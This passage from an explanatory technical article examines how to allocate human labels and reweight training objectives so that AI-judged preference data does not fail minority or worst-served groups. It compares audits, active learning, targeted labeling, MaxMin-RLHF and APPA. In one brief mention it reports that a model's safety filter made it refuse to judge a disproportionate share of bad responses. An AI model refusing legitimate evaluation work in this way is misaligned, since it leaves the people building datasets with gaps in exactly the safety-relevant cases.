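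The automatic reversals could do more direct harm. If the AI correctly labels a pair for a user who wanted a short answer, but most of the data favors long ones, the gap may be strongly negative. The method would then reverse the correct label to match the majority's preference. Xu and colleagues report only average results, so it is unclear how often either error occurs.

Evidence about AI judges suggests that both are realistic. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes judges that are right less often than their high confidence implies. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, while ChatGPT did the opposite. Fanar's safety filter also made it refuse to judge a disproportionate share of the bad responses, so a dataset labeled by Fanar would have gaps in the cases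 that matter for safety.

One possible remedy is to correct the judge's confidence before relying on it. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a judge's stated probabilities to match human choices within many overlapping groups at once. This made the judge more accurate and reduced errors in groups the researchers had specified as well as in groups they had not. A group with almost no human labels would still provide little evidence for the correction.

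A random audit is a cheaper safeguard. A team with 3,600 human labels for 60,000 pairs could use 600 of them on pairs drawn at random from the whole ranking, including the trusted part. If a type of mistake affects 1% of all pairs, the audit would contain about six examples and have a 0.2% chance of missing it entirely. For a mistake that affects one pair in 1,000, the chance of missing it would be 55%.

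Active learning can have the same blind spot without any AI labels. Zhao and Jun request labels for pairs whose confidence interval for the score difference includes zero. A pair with an interval from 0.5 to 2 gets no priority because the winner already seems clear, even though that interval is wider than one from −0.1 to 0.2. This is efficient if everyone's preferences follow one model, as they assume. But if a minority prefers the other answer, the interval describes the majority's preference, and the method stops collecting labels too soon.

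#### Choosing whose labels to buy

*Who Should We Listen to More?* divides the human budget among people as well as among pairs. The researchers use three additional language models to estimate how wrong the AI's label is likely to be for each person and pair. The estimated value of buying a human label is roughly

$$\text{expected error}\times w_i\times(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1},$$

where $U_i$ is the estimated accuracy of person $i$'s labels so far, $w_i$ is a priority set by the developer and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant (0.5 in the experiments). When $\rho$ is 1, the last factor disappears. When it is lower, people with inaccurate labels get more of the budget.

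The paper proves that maximizing average accuracy can leave a group below its minimum standard even when the budget could meet every group's minimum. For any set of minimums the budget can meet, there are group priorities that allow an optimal allocation to meet them all.

In the experiments, simulated people supplied the "human" labels for 20% of the pairs. On one dataset, the accuracy score for the worst-served tenth was 87.5 with this method and 81.8 with random selection. For the worst-served tenth, DPO training with this method recovered 72% to 105% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on all the true labels.

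Most of that benefit seems to come from finding bad AI labels rather than from favoring badly served people. With equal priorities, lowering $\rho$ from 1 to −5 raised the worst tenth's label accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Doubling the priority of a random tenth of people had a much larger effect. That tenth received over a third of the budget and its score rose by 9 to 10 points, but scores fell for the population as a whole and for the worst-served tenth. The method also depends on the three extra models, because the expected error will look small if they share the first model's mistake.

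### Objectives for the worst-served group

Once a team has its labels, it can change the training objective so that a small group counts for more. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replaced the average DPO loss with the loss of the worst-served group:

$$\min_\theta\max_g L_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\max_{\alpha}\sum_g\alpha_g L_g(\theta),\qquad \alpha_g\ge0,\quad\sum_g\alpha_g=1.$$

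$L_g(\theta)$ is the average DPO loss on group $g$'s pairs, and $\alpha_g$ is the group's weight. The two forms are equal because the weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. In practice, the algorithm changes the weights gradually. At each step, it draws a pair at random, raises the weight of that pair's group according to the loss, and updates the model in proportion to the new weight. It also multiplies by $N/N_g$, where $N$ is the number of pairs and $N_g$ is the number from that group, so that small groups are not at a disadvantage.

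The prompt includes the group's name, so the model can answer differently for each group. The researchers tested a close variant of this objective on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Over five runs, it gave the worst-served country a lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary training did. Egypt and Japan appear to have had the lowest accuracy at the start. Japan had the most data of the five, so a quota based only on group size would not have helped it.

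#### Groups with few labels or none

Reweighting cannot help a group that has no labels left. If $N_g=0$, there are no pairs to compute $L_g$ from. The algorithm draws the group with probability $N_g/N=0$, so the group's weight never rises and the group never contributes to an update.

Upweighting only partly helps groups with a few labels. Suppose a cut leaves 12 COBOL pairs and the team gives each one 50 times the normal weight. The pairs then have as much influence on training as 600 normally weighted pairs, but an estimate near 50% based on them still has a standard error of 14 points, compared with 2 points for 600 real labels. A large model may also memorize the 12 pairs. Its training loss on them would then fall, and a method that sets weights by training loss would reduce the group's weight even though the model still handled new COBOL questions badly.

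#### Finding the groups from the labels

*MaxMin-RLHF* can work without group names if the dataset records who gave each label. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best explains their choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters, and repeats. It then trains the language model with reinforcement learning, and each step uses the reward of the group that the language model currently serves worst.

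In a test with 60 raters simulated by GPT-4 in two groups, the algorithm put every rater in the correct group by the fourth round. The paper also shows that without this step, a single reward model's accuracy for one group fell from 70.4% when the groups were equal in size to 42.0% when the other group was ten times larger.

On one of three datasets, the language model trained with two rewards had win rates of 57.5% and 60.0% for the two groups. A model trained with a single reward had win rates of 55.1% and 45.1% when the groups were mixed ten to one, and 56.0% and 52.0% when they were equal in size. The comparison with equal groups is fairer because the two-reward model seems to have trained on equal groups too. On the other two datasets, that comparison shows gains of only 1 to 3 points, and the test had just 50 instructions. It is therefore uncertain whether the algorithm can pick out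 a small minority. If the developer asks for two groups and there is a small third one, the algorithm will assign its raters to one of the other two.

#### Softer weights

A strict focus on the worst group can cost the others, and Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that it may lower average performance. APPA, the method that Srewa and colleagues propose, keeps every group involved. It tracks a running average $h_g$ of each group's reward and sets the weights to

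$$\alpha_g=\frac{e^{(1-h_g)/T}}{\sum_{g'}e^{(1-h_{g'})/T}},\qquad T=0.1.$$

If two groups have average rewards of 0.8 and 0.7, APPA gives them weights of 27% and 73%. When the groups' rewards are almost equal, APPA switches to a plain average.

The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B on an international survey, where a higher score means the model's answers match a country's opinions more closely.

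| Training reward | Predicting opinions: average | Predicting opinions: worst country | Ranking answers: average | Ranking answers: worst country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.839 | 0.812 | 0.469 | 0.359 |
| Worst group only | 0.834 | 0.808 | 0.475 | 0.420 |
| APPA | 0.861 | 0.843 | 0.511 | 0.461 |

Across countries, APPA improved both the average and the worst score, and the worst country's ranking score was 28% higher than with a plain average. The results were less consistent on a survey of groups within the United States. Training on the worst group alone gave two of the three models a slightly higher worst ranking score than APPA did, and it gave the smallest model a higher average score for predicting opinions (0.823 compared with 0.780).

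APPA needs a separate estimate of each group's opinions, which comes from a model trained on survey data. The researchers also used these estimates to score the results. If a group's estimate is poor because few of its members answered the survey, the training and the test will be wrong in the same way.

Distributionally robust DPO doesn't need named groups because it trains for the worst mixture of data that is still close to the observed one. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists its limits: labels can be systematically wrong, the measure of closeness may not match human judgment, and training for the worst case can lower average performance. The method protects only against changes covered by the chosen set of mixtures. It also gives more weight to pairs with high loss, which include mislabeled ones.

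### Costs and protection compared

| Approach | What it needs | Main cost | Effect on the average in tests | Groups nobody has named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas | Named groups and a way to find them | Screening, and fewer labels for everyone else | With DRoP, 1.1 points below random on half of CIFAR-100 | Slightly worse off than with random selection |
| Diversity | An embedding and a measure of usefulness | A first model to score the examples | With GIST, 1 to 2 points above random on 30–50% of ImageNet | Protected only if the embedding separates them |
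| Targeted human labels | An AI judge that is right about most pairs | AI labels for every pair and several rounds of training | With RLTHF, win rates 2.5 to 5.6 points above random human labels | Protected only where the AI's mistakes look doubtful |
| Worst-group objectives | Labels from every group, with group names or rater identities | More complex training, sometimes with a reward model for each group | Often higher with APPA, but a strict focus on the worst group can lower it | Usually none |

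The figures for average performance come from different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the approaches. Quotas are the safest choice for a group that a team can name and find, because the labels they require add new information about that group. A worst-group objective can then make fuller use of those labels. Targeted human labels are probably the best value when AI labels are good overall, as long as some of the budget goes to a random audit.

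Random selection is still the fallback for groups that nobody has thought of, because it doesn't depend on anyone's guess about where the problems are. Using fewer labels for random selection makes it more likely that the random part misses a rare kind of request. If a team uses 4,000 of its 6,000 labels for random selection and 2,000 for quotas and corrections, a kind of request that occurs once in 1,000 has a 1.8% chance of being absent from the random part, compared with 0.25% if all 6,000 were random. For a kind that occurs once in 10,000, the chance rises from 55% to 67%.
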